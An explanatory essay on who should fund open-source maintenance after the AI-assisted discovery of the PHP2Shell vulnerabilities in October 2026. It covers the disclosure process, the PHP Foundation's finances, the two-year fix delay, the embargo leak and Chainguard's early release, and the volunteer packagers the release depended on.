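# Who should pay for open-source maintenance after the AI-found PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026

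## PHP, the people who maintain it, and how a security report becomes a fix

PHP is a programming language for building websites. When a visitor asks for a page, the web server runs a PHP program, which usually fetches text and pictures from a database, puts the page together and sends it back. WordPress, Drupal and TYPO3, three systems for managing websites, are PHP applications and depend on the PHP engine, the program that reads and runs PHP code. *Who Keeps the Web Running?* (Hamerel, 2026) cites a survey by the firm W3Techs, which found that in August 2026 PHP was used by 70.3% of the websites whose server-side language the firm could identify. The press often shortens this to 70% of all websites.

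On 21 October 2026 the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, now nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run programs on other people's web servers. Researchers at OpenAI and the security firms Calif and Wiz had reported the flaws after AI-assisted audits. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, the PHP Foundation (2026) admitted that signs of one flaw had first appeared in 2024 and that the fix had stalled partly for lack of people. This raised the question of who should pay to maintain software that much of the web uses for free.

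### What open source allows, and what maintainers do

PHP is open source, which means its licence lets anyone download, run, change and share the code without paying. A bank can install PHP on a thousand servers without signing a contract or telling anyone, but it then has no supplier to call when something breaks and no right to a repair by a given date.

Repairs come from maintainers, the people, paid or unpaid, who review, fix and release a project's code. Much of their job is reading proposed changes ("pull requests") to work out whether each one does what its author intended, whether it breaks programs that other people wrote years ago, and whether it is worth maintaining. Courtney Robertson, who once directed company money to the PHP Foundation as an employee of the web host GoDaddy, reports in *Who pays for the next pull request review?* (2026) that in 2025 the Foundation's contractors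 reviewed or commented on 1,685 pull requests that other people had sent to PHP's core. They also wrote 662 of their own that the project accepted, across nine code repositories. The 1,685 includes pull requests that got a one-line comment as well as those that got a week of careful review, so it can't be converted into hours.

Few people can do this work. Developers write the PHP engine in C, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and fluency in PHP itself is little help. In *2027 Applications for Contractors are Open*, Elizabeth Barron (2026), the Foundation's executive director, asks applicants for experience in C and systems programming and warns PHP developers that the job is not for them.

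### From a private report to a patched server

The person who finds a flaw in PHP may be a salaried researcher, as at Calif, Wiz and OpenAI, or someone working alone in the evenings. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) asks finders to report the flaw through a confidential form on GitHub, the site that hosts PHP's code, and not to post about it on public issue trackers or social media. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it private until a fix is ready, and then the project tells all users at once. The Foundation explains why in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written for people who run PHP libraries and applications rather than the engine. A public code change with a title like "fix SQL injection" reveals the flaw before users have a fix to install.

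The next step is triage, in which somebody reads the report, tries to reproduce the fault and decides whether it is a vulnerability. The guide lists four questions to answer when reading a report: what the weakness is, who can trigger it and from where, what an attacker gains, and which versions have it. It also warns maintainers never to run a stranger's attack code on their own machine, which holds their passwords and signing keys, and recommends a disposable, isolated machine instead. The PHP security team, a small group of volunteers and Foundation-funded developers that includes Alexandre Daubois, triages reports about the engine. Its members test on Linux, macOS and Windows with "sanitizers", tools that flag when a program misuses memory. A written policy excludes some reports, such as those about faults that appear only in non-standard builds. AI tools help the team spot duplicates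 and check attack code, but Daubois says a person makes every decision.

The same people rate the severity of each vulnerability. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores for flaws that are easier to exploit and can do more damage. Both October flaws scored 9.2 because they could let an outsider run their own program on the server (remote code execution) without logging in. A confirmed vulnerability also gets a CVE, a public identifier that helps everyone responding to it confirm they mean the same flaw. The PHP project has issued its own CVEs since 2019, while projects that rely on GitHub to issue them can wait weeks.

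Then someone has to write the patch, in a private copy of the code. The guide advises starting with a test that fails on the faulty version, then fixing the fault, then searching for the same mistake elsewhere, because attackers will look for it once the fix is public. The maintainers then decide which older versions also get the fix. In October they fixed four versions in all. Faults in the engine are harder to fix because many extensions written by outsiders rely on its internals, and a change that is incompatible with them can break working websites. This is one reason the PHP2Shell fix took so long. Volunteers and paid developers both write patches. The PHP Foundation had its paid security people working on PHP2Shell from 11 August, eventually through weekends and around the clock, and says that without its funding several people could not have worked on it full time. The Foundation was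 asking for donations when it wrote that, but volunteers with day jobs probably could not have done the same for ten weeks.

From the first report until the release, those involved agree to keep the details secret under an embargo. GitHub's form has no field for a disclosure date, so the maintainers and the finder agree on the timetable informally. More people are told as the release approaches. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) passed on the security team's public notice, which gave the hour of the release and the severity but no technical details. By then Laravel, a company that makes tools and hosting services for PHP developers, was using paid staff time to work directly with the Foundation on getting patched versions into the templates from which it builds servers.

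According to the guide, maintainers should publish the repaired version first and the advisory (the notice that explains the flaw) within minutes or hours, because attackers can compare the old and new code to work out what changed. PHP (2026) publishes source code and ready-made Windows versions. The Windows versions depend on a contractor, Shivam Mathur, who wrote 95% of the 2025 changes to the tool that builds them. The PHP Foundation (2026) acknowledges in its *Impact and Transparency Report 2025* that PHP would have no Windows maintainer without him.

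Most Linux server administrators install PHP as a package that someone else has built from the source code. *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages in October. Companies also do this work commercially. Zend, for example, has its own edition of PHP, and the August release notes for it open with a list of fixes from the community (Zend, 2026).

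The last step is the job of whoever runs the server, usually an employee of the website's owner or of a hosting company. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), an advisory from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, told organisations to prepare to patch immediately or to consider disconnecting exposed applications from public networks. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October.

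### Who runs PHP, and who pays its developers

The researchers who find flaws and the administrators who install fixes are often salaried. Whether the people who do the work in between get paid depends largely on the PHP Foundation, which does not run the PHP project.

No company or person owns the language. Contributors propose changes in public documents and vote on them, and proposals from the Foundation's own people can fail. In 2025 the project declined one by a Foundation contractor, Gina P. Banyard, to phase out some of PHP's automatic conversions between types of data. The security team also runs separately from the Foundation, although the Foundation pays some of its members. The Foundation has its own Ecosystem Security Team, which works alongside the security team and mainly helps the maintainers of PHP libraries and applications. The Foundation contributes to PHP's core by paying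 contractors, who made about 42% of the changes ("commits") to it in 2025 and wrote 25% of the pull requests that fixed bugs. The rest came from volunteers and from people working on their employers' time.

In October there was confusion about how many people do this work. Tom's Hardware stated in the headline of *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* (2026) that the project had "only one full-time employee". The figure comes from a Reuters interview with Barron, which Pakistan's Express Tribune carried as *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). Her full answer was "one full-time staff member (that's me) and 14 mostly part-time contractors". The only employee is therefore the director, and contractors repair the engine. The PHP Foundation's *Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) listed 13 contractors in eight countries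 in July, and another joined in September. "Mostly part-time" leaves room for exceptions, including a full-time security post. The headline is accurate about employees but misleading about the size of the workforce, which is still small. Tom's Hardware mentioned the contractors further down, but it also described the Foundation as overseeing the language, a role the Foundation expressly disclaims.

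The money comes from donations and grants. A separate nonprofit, Open Source Collective, holds it and handles contracts and payments for a 10% fee, and payment processors take a few per cent more. The accounts in the PHP Foundation's 2025 report, in US dollars, are as follows.

| Period | Donated | Fees | Received after fees | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 712,484 | 90,273 | 622,211 | 133,285 |
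| 2023 | 478,767 | 60,098 | 418,669 | 275,181 |
| 2024 | 683,550 | 83,110 | 600,440 | 635,487 |
| 2025 | 730,534 | 85,343 | 645,191 | 784,376 |

In 2025 the Foundation chose to spend about $139,000 more than it received so that it could keep its developers while it looked for more sponsors. It could afford this because it had spent so little at first. Over the whole period in the table, it received roughly $458,000 more than it spent, enough to cover about three more deficits the size of 2025's. The sums are still modest. If all the money spent in 2025 had gone to the eleven contractors then working, each would have received about $71,000.

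Contributions came from 536 organisations and individuals, substantially fewer than the year before, although the total rose by 7%. The Foundation names Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency first among its largest sponsors, followed by JetBrains (which makes programming tools), Automattic (the company behind WordPress.com) and GoDaddy. The first three were "platinum" sponsors, according to its thank-you note that December (PHP Foundation, 2025), and that rank can bring influence. JetBrains has a seat on the Foundation's otherwise unpaid board. Barron (2026), in *Roman Pronskiy Leaves The PHP Foundation Board and Brent Roose Joins*, calls it the JetBrains Platinum Sponsor seat. JetBrains also supplied the executive director in 2025.

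Some of the money is for specific work. The Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the 2024 security audit and for 530 hours of work on the part of PHP that moves data in and out. In May 2026, *Announcing the Ecosystem Security Team at The PHP Foundation* (PHP Foundation, 2026) reported a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security programme, to pay for one full-time security engineer for six months. Volker Dusch took time off from his regular employer to fill the post. The same grant covers Daniel Scherzer, who arrived in September. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) describes him as a short-term addition to deal with bugs that don't qualify as vulnerabilities. Grants like these paid for much of the extra capacity PHP had in 2026, and the six months of funding for the full-time engineer, counted from May, end in November.

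### Why free software runs short of money

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. PHP's code fits this definition well. A million more websites can run it without taking anything from the existing ones, and a company that gave nothing gets a security fix on the same day as one that gave $50,000.

Suppose, for illustration, that one more engineer costs $100,000 a year and spares each of 10,000 companies $50 a year in expected losses from break-ins. Together the companies gain $500,000, five times the cost. But each company gains only $50, so none has a business reason to hire the engineer, and each does best if the others pay. This is called free riding, and it can happen without bad faith. A finance director who cuts the company's donation saves money and will probably never see the consequence.

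The argument predicts too little funding rather than none. A company that earns enough from PHP may come out ahead even if it pays for everybody else, and JetBrains, which sells tools to PHP programmers, is at least close to that position. Hamerel gives the same reason for Les-Tilleuls.coop, a French co-operative of about 80 people that sponsors the Foundation because its business depends on PHP. She complains that much larger companies do not give in proportion to how much they benefit from it.

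We can't determine the size of the shortfall from theory. Barron told Reuters that PHP is "incredibly underfunded". A fundraiser can be expected to say that, but the sums spent on PHP applications are striking. *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (Bergmann, 2026) points out that Germany has budgeted €108 million over four years to develop its standard system for federal websites, a PHP application, and move agencies onto it. Bergmann compares this with the Foundation's $730,534 but declines to conclude from the two numbers that PHP deserves better. He is right to be careful, since most of the German money pays for migrating websites, and Germany also supports PHP directly through the Sovereign Tech Agency.

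PHP's code is a public good that anyone can copy for free without limit, but its maintainers' attention is limited. Daubois can't spend the same hour on two reports, and this matters more now that AI has made bug reports easy to write. Another website using PHP adds no work for the project until someone connected with it, or someone's AI tool, sends a report.

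## Why one PHP flaw took two years to fix

### The 2024 audit and the first signs

In 2024 PHP underwent its first external security audit in years. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for it, and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges security reviews, organised it. The French firm Quarkslab did the work over about two months. According to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the auditors worked out who might attack PHP and how, read code by hand, tested the running program and checked the cryptography. The budget would not cover all the code, so they concentrated on the most critical parts.

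The auditors, Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues, found two high-severity, six medium-severity and nine low-severity problems, plus ten informational findings. The heise online article *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* counted 27 vulnerabilities, which is too many if ten of them were only informational. It also reported that Quarkslab thought well of the code overall.

Repairing the faults took longer than finding them. *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025) dates its first version to 6 September 2024. In February 2025 the auditors removed the details of the security issues "until fixes are applied", so some repairs were evidently still missing five months after they delivered their findings. The grant had paid for a list of problems, and a small group of developers then had to find time to fix them.

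The flaw that later became CVE-2026-109618 was apparently not on that list. A core developer under contract to the PHP Foundation noticed the first signs of it while fixing one of the problems Quarkslab had reported. In 2024 the developers could imagine how an attacker might use it, but the PHP Foundation says nobody found a concrete way to do so, and that other problems with a clear impact got more attention. The Foundation gives the year of the discovery but not the month, so "two years" is approximate. If the developer noticed the problem at the very end of 2024, the fix came just under 22 months later.

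### What goes wrong inside PHP

Both October flaws can arise when PHP stops a request partway through. PHP limits how much memory a single request may use, so that one badly written page cannot exhaust the server's memory. When a request reaches the limit, PHP stops it immediately and cleans up what it left behind.

The out-of-memory flaw, CVE-2026-109618, lies in that clean-up. If the request stops when PHP has filled in only part of an internal record, the clean-up code treats the unfinished record as valid and corrupts the server's memory.

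The stale-state flaw, CVE-2026-109619, lets one visitor's request affect a later one. A PHP "worker" is a process that answers many requests in turn and reuses the same memory for them. If a fatal error interrupts a request at the wrong point, the worker can keep a record of where some data was stored after PHP has released that memory. A later request may look in that location and use whatever is there now.

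Mistakes like these often just crash the program, but an attacker who can influence what ends up in the damaged memory may be able to make the server run their own instructions. Researchers demonstrated this for the out-of-memory flaw with PHP's default settings on Apache, a common web server, when PHP runs inside the server process. The attack worked before any of the website's own code had run, so careful programming by the site's owner would not have prevented it. The finder of the stale-state flaw demonstrated an attack on a real application in the same kind of setup. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) listed settings that would reduce the danger but warned that only an update would remove it.

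### The repairs the team could not choose between

Nearly every request passes through PHP's memory management and error handling, so a mistake in repairing them could affect almost every website that runs PHP. The security team developed several competing repairs. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) attributes one drawback to each: one broke backward compatibility, another added a denial-of-service risk, and a third required changes to thousands of third-party extensions. The Foundation lists the same three drawbacks but doesn't match them to particular repairs, and it says "many" extensions rather than thousands.

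Website owners who fear that an incompatible update will break their sites tend to postpone updates, including security fixes. By accepting a denial-of-service weakness, which lets an attacker knock a site offline, the team would have traded a theoretical break-in for what might be an easier attack. Changing the extensions would have meant getting many independent authors to change their code at about the same time, which the Foundation says "seemed impossible to coordinate". Secrecy would have made this even harder, since the team could hardly have explained the reason to so many people without revealing the flaw.

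The team decided by consensus, so in practice a member with a serious objection could delay a fix, and every proposed fix had a drawback serious enough to object to. Leaving the flaw unfixed also had a drawback, but required no one's approval. The Foundation says that team members "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice", and that work on the fix stalled and restarted repeatedly over months.

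Accounts differ on how much work that was. Greig wrote in The Record that "officials took no action" after the audit, and that the Foundation had decided against acting in 2024. The Foundation says developers drafted several fixes and kept returning to them. Its account is probably closer to the truth, because Greig cites no evidence beyond the Foundation's statement and himself quotes its line about stalling and restarting. But the Foundation does not say when the drafting began, and "over months" could mean a small part of the two years, so perhaps nobody worked on the problem in 2024. On either account, users had no fix until October 2026.

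### Ten weeks in 2026

The PHP Foundation and Alpha-Omega, one of its funders, scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model earlier in 2026, but the memory problem became the top priority only in August. The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August, a Calif researcher whom the Foundation names as Ryan A reported a working remote code execution attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

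Accounts differ on who found the flaws. Greig reports that Calif, on social media, credited another researcher with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit. He also names the security firm Trail of Bits among those who found the flaws, whereas the Foundation says only that Trail of Bits has been auditing PHP more recently. A developer paid by the Foundation had seen signs of the problem two years before any of them, and the 2026 researchers added proof that an attack would work.

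Two teams reported the same root cause on the same day, and a third followed within two weeks. This suggests that by the summer of 2026 any skilled group with good AI tools, including attackers, could have found the flaw. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out. The attempt also came before the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online on 20 October. The flaw was clearly becoming harder to keep secret, although one recorded attempt does not show that anyone broke in and is not evidence about 2024 or 2025.

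The Foundation's security staff and the volunteers had the fix ready 71 days after the first reports, and the project released it on 21 October, a day earlier than planned because of a leak. The Dev Dispatch's *PHP 8.5.12 veröffentlicht* (2026) reprints the official list of changes, which lists a single fix for both flaws and credits it to five developers. The security team also wrote minimal patches for PHP 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, which the project had stopped supporting.

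### Which causes money could have removed

The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the security team's decision-making and its lack of resources. It wrote this in a post that also asked companies for money, which gave it a reason to emphasise the lack of resources. It had no such reason to invent problems with decision-making, so that part of its account is easier to believe. Some press coverage left that part out. Tom's Hardware, for instance, blamed only a lack of staff and funding in its headline.

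The Foundation also had enough money to pay another engineer to work on the problem when the first signs appeared. By the end of 2024, it had received about $597,000 more than it had spent since its launch, enough for roughly eleven months at that year's rate of spending. It had good reason to be careful with this reserve, since contractors need to know it can pay them next year.

The PHP Foundation may not have known that there was a flaw to spend its money on. In the same post, as Greig quotes it, the Foundation says that a serious vulnerability whose fix was stuck on hard trade-offs "would now reach the PHP Foundation leadership much sooner". This implies that the leadership heard about this one late. The security team is separate from the Foundation, so the people who knew about the flaw apparently couldn't approve spending. A larger budget alone would not have fixed that, but paying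 someone to keep the two groups in touch might have. The Foundation says that Volker Dusch, its grant-funded security engineer, significantly improved communication between them.

The Foundation blames the delay on the lack of a known attack, the small number of experts, the fear of making the wrong choice and the consensus rule. Money would have helped with some of these more than others.

#### No known attack

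The Foundation could have paid somebody to look for an attack. In 2026, Calif reported one twelve days after starting its audit. A search in 2024 might not have found one, because Quarkslab's specialists had just spent two months on PHP without reporting such an attack, and the AI tools of the time were much weaker. As the tools improved, searching became cheaper and more likely to succeed. A second look in late 2025 or early 2026 might well have worked, but someone would have had to remember that an old theoretical problem was worth revisiting.

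#### Too few experts

Few developers knew the engine well enough to make the repair, and they had many other responsibilities. Funders can free up their time fairly quickly by paying other people to read reports and review routine changes, as happened when Alexandre Daubois arrived in July 2026 to help the security team. Training new experts takes much longer, because they need long experience with the engine before anyone will trust them to change its memory management.

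The purpose of the money also matters. When the PHP Foundation announced the Ecosystem Security Team in May 2026, it said that donations primarily pay for developers who work on the language, while grants fund projects such as the 2024 audit. A grant for an audit ends when the auditors deliver their report, just as the maintainers start on repairs. If the Sovereign Tech Agency had also paid for a year of repairs, the developer who noticed the memory problem might have had time to pursue it. Even then, the flaw might not have been fixed sooner, because the team would still have had to agree on a repair.

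#### Fear of the wrong choice

Some of this fear came from uncertainty, which testing can reduce. With more money, the team could have tried each repair on a large collection of extensions and real websites and counted what broke. It could even have paid the developers of the most widely used extensions to adapt their code. The rest was fear of being blamed for approving a repair that takes down thousands of websites, when nobody complains about a theoretical flaw they have never heard of. Pay does not change this much, though it is probably easier to ask a paid developer to take that risk than to ask a volunteer.

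#### The consensus rule

Changing the rule costs nothing, and the security team has since begun moving from consensus towards majority decisions. Money can't substitute for that change, and hiring more engineers under a consensus rule could even have made agreement harder, because there would have been more people to persuade.

The events of August 2026 are the best evidence of what delayed the fix, but they don't clearly show how much each cause mattered. After months of stalling, the team agreed on one repair within ten weeks of seeing a working attack. This suggests the lack of a known attack mattered most, since proof of one made every drawback on the list seem tolerable. However, by then the Foundation also had staff whose main job was security, and they must have shortened the work. The team might still have been arguing, even with those staff, if it hadn't seen a working attack.

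The delay supports the case for funding, but less strongly than the Foundation's appeal suggests. Money sped up the repair once the team had decided to make it. To bring that decision forward, the Foundation would have needed to pay for specific work, such as searching for an attack or testing the competing repairs, or for someone responsible for following up on unfinished fixes. A general increase in donations might have gone to language development, as most earlier donations did.

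### The November patches

On 23 October, two days after the emergency release, the project announced another flaw, CVE-2026-115560, in the feature that tracks the progress of file uploads. The Next Web's *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (2026) explains that an attack would need an unusual combination of settings and application code. Barron, the Foundation's director, told The Register that the Foundation did not expect this combination in practice. The project advised administrators to turn the feature off and left the fix for the next routine release.

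The fix for this flaw was also delayed, but unlike in 2024, the team had chosen to wait. It had judged the risk, told users and given them a way to protect themselves in the meantime, though the decision could still have turned out badly.

The routine release on 19 November fixed 17 vulnerabilities, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜's *「PHP」で17件の脆弱性に対処、認証不要のリモートコード実行につながる“致命的”なものも* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that seven were critical flaws that could let attackers run code, including one left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Most website owners were in less danger than the number of flaws might imply. *PHP 19 November 2026 Security Releases* (2026), by mySites.guru, which sells tools for managing websites, told customers that default WordPress and Joomla sites were not exposed. In October the PHP project had "strongly encouraged"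 everyone to update immediately, but the *PHP 8.5.13 Release Announcement* only encouraged users to upgrade.

The incomplete October fix is the most relevant evidence for judging the delay. The Foundation's security staff gave it their full attention for ten weeks, used AI tools to help check it, and tested it against attacks sent in by several outside firms, yet it still missed something. This part of PHP is hard to repair correctly, so the team members who had worried about shipping the wrong repair had reason to be cautious.

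But the same fact counts against waiting for a perfect repair. The October release blocked the attacks that researchers had demonstrated, and the team fixed the remaining gaps 29 days later. If it had released an imperfect repair in 2025, it could have found and fixed the gaps while, as far as anyone knows, nobody had a working attack. Instead it did this after the flaw had become world news and attackers were studying the patch. An early repair could also have alerted attackers to the flaw, but that risk was probably smaller in 2025, when working out an attack from a patch still took more skill and time.

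It is less clear whether haste caused the other critical flaws in the November release. Some may have been in PHP for years. Publicity about one flaw draws researchers to the code around it, and firms were already auditing PHP with better tools than anyone had used before, so we would expect more discoveries even if the October repair had been flawless. In either case, the same small group had to fix the flaws. They had 29 days between the two releases, and the project had also scheduled PHP 8.6.0, the next version of the language, for 19 November.

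## How the emergency release depended on volunteers and trust

By mid-October PHP's developers had a fix, but only as source code, and most administrators do not install PHP from source. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) interviewed the Foundation's security engineer about the remaining steps. The fix had to pass through Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which supply Linux systems. It also had to reach the official images on Docker Hub (ready-made software bundles that companies use to start their servers), and then all the images that other people build on top of those. Cloudflare and other firewall companies needed time to write rules that would protect sites slow to update.

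PHP has no list of its users, and the team had no direct contact at some of the large cloud hosts, so OpenAI and Wiz approached those companies on its behalf. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, says close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo. If each of 100 companies independently had a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 37% (0.99^100). Nobody knows the real odds, but every extra company made a leak more likely, and PHP could not have protected most of its users without telling many companies.

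### The leak and the new release date

The vulnerabilities stayed secret for about ten weeks. According to the PHP Foundation, the two CVE numbers began circulating online at around 15:00 UTC on Tuesday 20 October. A CVE number reveals little by itself, but these two confirmed that there were vulnerabilities to find. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that a user who later admitted a part in the leak had not known about any restrictions. If that is true, the user broke no promise, and somebody who had promised secrecy had probably already let the information out.

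Calif, whose researcher had reported the out-of-memory flaw in August, then made things worse. The Foundation said, according to Greig, that Calif "mistakenly published a video" of its attack working against several targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and, the Foundation says, sped up other people's attempts to write an attack. InfoQ's *全网恐慌48小时，拯救互联网的却是一个“无名之辈”*, a Chinese article, attributes the video to another security company, Chainguard. The Foundation is more likely to be right, because it openly criticised Chainguard for something else and so had no reason to shield the company here.

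The PHP project responded by bringing the release forward by one day, from Thursday 22 October to Wednesday 21 October. Some accounts mention two days because the CVE numbers leaked two days before the original date. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) puts the leak one day before the scheduled disclosure, which is correct counting from the new date. Greig wrote on the Wednesday that rumours had begun on the Monday. That is earlier than the Foundation's date for the CVE leak, but Chainguard's chief executive also remembers rumours on the Monday, so both dates may be right.

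In its public notice, which Redmond quotes, the security team set the release for 14:00 UTC and reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or if "evidence of active exploitation" appeared. The release did not come much earlier than planned, and it came about twenty-two and a half hours after the CVE numbers leaked. The Foundation says it could not release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. For at least part of that time, the fix existed as working source code but was not yet packaged for users to install.

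Daniel Scherzer, the release manager for PHP 8.5, published the code at 13:35 UTC after four hours' sleep. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) describes how he ran three commands that published the fix for every version at once. Scherzer could see the fix before the release but chose not to install it on his own website. He said the community had given him access so that he could help release PHP, and that he was not important enough to get early protection. The podcast mentions no rule or technical barrier that would have stopped him.

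### Chainguard's early release and its defence

Chainguard had published images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC that morning, more than six hours before the agreed time. The company supplies other businesses with container images and had received the patch in advance to prepare them. The Foundation said that attackers could now study the fix in binary form while every other PHP user waited, and that Chainguard had "disregarded weeks of work by many parties".

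Chainguard did not answer The Record's request for comment, but its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision to publish on LinkedIn. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives his account. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the company found the same problem with its own tools and a leading AI model, using a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It received the full details on Saturday and helped test the fixes. By Tuesday night, Lorenc says, several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild. He decided to publish after a video call with other researchers.

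He gives three reasons: Chainguard had found and exploited the flaw with very little effort, a lot was already public, and attacks had begun. He adds that coordinated disclosure guidelines allow early release once there is evidence of attacks, and that anyone could use the images, not just Chainguard's customers. He also apologised for the stress he had caused PHP's maintainers.

Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that no vendor had confirmed an exploit. He says the group's Slack channel had reports only of people "probing, trying to exploit". He also says Lorenc acted without communicating with the PHP team, but Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Both accounts could be true if Lorenc told the group after deciding and Adermann means that nobody consulted PHP first. Barnes points out that neither man says exactly who heard what, or when.

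Other companies' records support part of each account. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out. According to the Chinese InfoQ article, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, counted thousands in the ten hours before the announcement. But the Foundation tracked the attack code that circulated on Tuesday evening and found none that worked. Dusch checked several of the screenshots posted as proof and found that the attacks worked only against a specially modified container. Nobody has published evidence that the attempts succeeded, so Lorenc seems to have overstated what the vendors had confirmed.

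His worry was still reasonable. He told reporters that knowing a program has a flaw is now enough to find it, even in a program as large as PHP, and his own company had just done so in one night. If he is right, the embargo lost much of its value once rumours were circulating, and Chainguard's images helped attackers less than the Foundation suggests.

That is a better argument for everybody releasing early than for one company doing it. Chainguard's images protected existing users and anyone who could switch within a few hours. People who relied on Debian's packages still had to wait, while attackers had a repaired copy to compare with the old one. Dusch says people can now turn a patch, or even a binary, into an attack much faster than before. Barnes makes another strong objection, that somebody is always probing, so no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it.

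The early images may have done little direct harm. Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* on 30 October that a wave of mass website hacks had largely been averted, and nobody has traced an attack to Chainguard's images. The harm to the next embargo could be greater, because a distributor that expects a competitor to publish six hours early has a reason to publish seven hours early. PHP could leave Chainguard off its list next time, but then the people who run Chainguard's images would get their fix late.

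Better funding could have shortened the wait, though it would not have prevented Calif's mistake or changed Lorenc's mind. If every important distributor had somebody on call who could build and test packages within a couple of hours, PHP could have released on Tuesday evening, before Chainguard had a decision to make.

### Who worked for pay and who did not

The people who wrote the fix were paid, although much of the press coverage was about volunteers. Dusch credited Ilija Tovilo, Arnaud Le Blanc and Jakub Zelenka, three developers whom the Foundation pays to work full time. Most of the unpaid work came after the fix was written.

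| Work | Who did it | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the fix | Tovilo, Le Blanc, Zelenka | The PHP Foundation |
| Communicating with outside companies | Dusch | Alpha-Omega, through the Foundation |
| Triage on the security team | Volunteers and contractors | The Foundation, for the contractors only |
| Publishing the release | Scherzer | He volunteered as release manager; a grant pays for his other security work |
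| Official Docker images | Docker's library maintainers | Nobody, according to PHP Architect |
| Packages for Debian and Ubuntu | Ondřej Surý | Nobody |

PHP Architect also reports that the two packagers for Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat were on holiday and interrupted their plans so they could package PHP a day early. The show notes call them "Remy and Andres", probably misspelling the names of Ondřej and Remi Collet, who is known for his PHP packages for Red Hat systems. In August the Foundation's security team had told people who maintain PHP libraries and applications that handling a report well "does not mean dropping everything or working weekends", and that they do not owe anyone heroics. This is sensible advice, but the PHP release two months later depended on people interrupting their holidays.

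A company that gives money to the PHP Foundation does not automatically support the people in the last two rows. They work downstream of PHP, so the Foundation would have to decide to pay them from a budget that already fell short in 2025. Companies also have less reason to think of them, since few people notice a packager who does the job well. InfoQ reports that people running servers spent 21 October working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the package, and how to tell whether it had arrived.

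### Ondřej Surý

Surý became famous for a few days, when The Atlantic published an article titled "The Man Who Saved the Internet Yesterday" and the BBC described him in similar terms. He lives in Czechia and is director of DNS engineering at the Internet Systems Consortium, a nonprofit that develops software for the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. He packages PHP outside that job, and the Foundation does not pay him.

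Hindustan Times' *Ondřej Surý* (2026) describes Surý as a volunteer who helps to maintain and automate PHP's packages. Automation lets one person with a full-time job keep several versions of PHP available at once. It also makes the dependence on that person easy to overlook, because packages keep arriving whether or not anyone is ready to take over. When a build fails, someone still has to understand why, and someone has to hold the passwords and keys needed to add new packages to the repository.

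He told Czech Radio that he had felt responsibility towards people, not pressure or stress, according to the headline of Radiožurnál's *Český programátor o záchraně webů* (2026). Three weeks later, Σγούρδου (2026), in *«Δεν μπορώ να απογοητεύσω όσους βασίζονται σ' εμένα»*, quoted him as saying that he could not let down those who rely on him. His sense of duty sounds sincere, and it helps to explain why the packages were ready. It also means that the companies using them did not need to offer him anything. He has no contract with them, and a new job, an illness or a change of heart could end the arrangement without notice.

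#### Does everything hang on one man?

In a widely shared post on X, the software developer Ian Landsman described explaining to his wife that one man maintains most of the world's PHP distributions, and that everybody would be in trouble if something happened to him. The Chinese InfoQ article calls this claim exaggerated but not far from the truth. *The one guy who manages most of PHP distribution is a volunteer* (Moren, 2026) repeats Landsman's claim in its title. Moren runs his own Linux server and had always wondered why it got its PHP updates from an address called "ppa:ondrej/php".

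Surý did not write the fix, and his repository is not the only source of PHP packages. Red Hat systems get PHP from other people, the official Docker images have their own maintainers, Shivam Mathur handles the Windows versions, and Zend sells its own edition. Debian and Ubuntu's security teams can also publish a fix for the PHP version that comes with the system, though many people use Surý's repository because they want a different version. Nobody in this coverage counts the servers that use it, so saying that "most" do is a guess. Hamerel is more accurate when she writes that a massive part of the web rests on "a few dozen developers", many of them volunteers.

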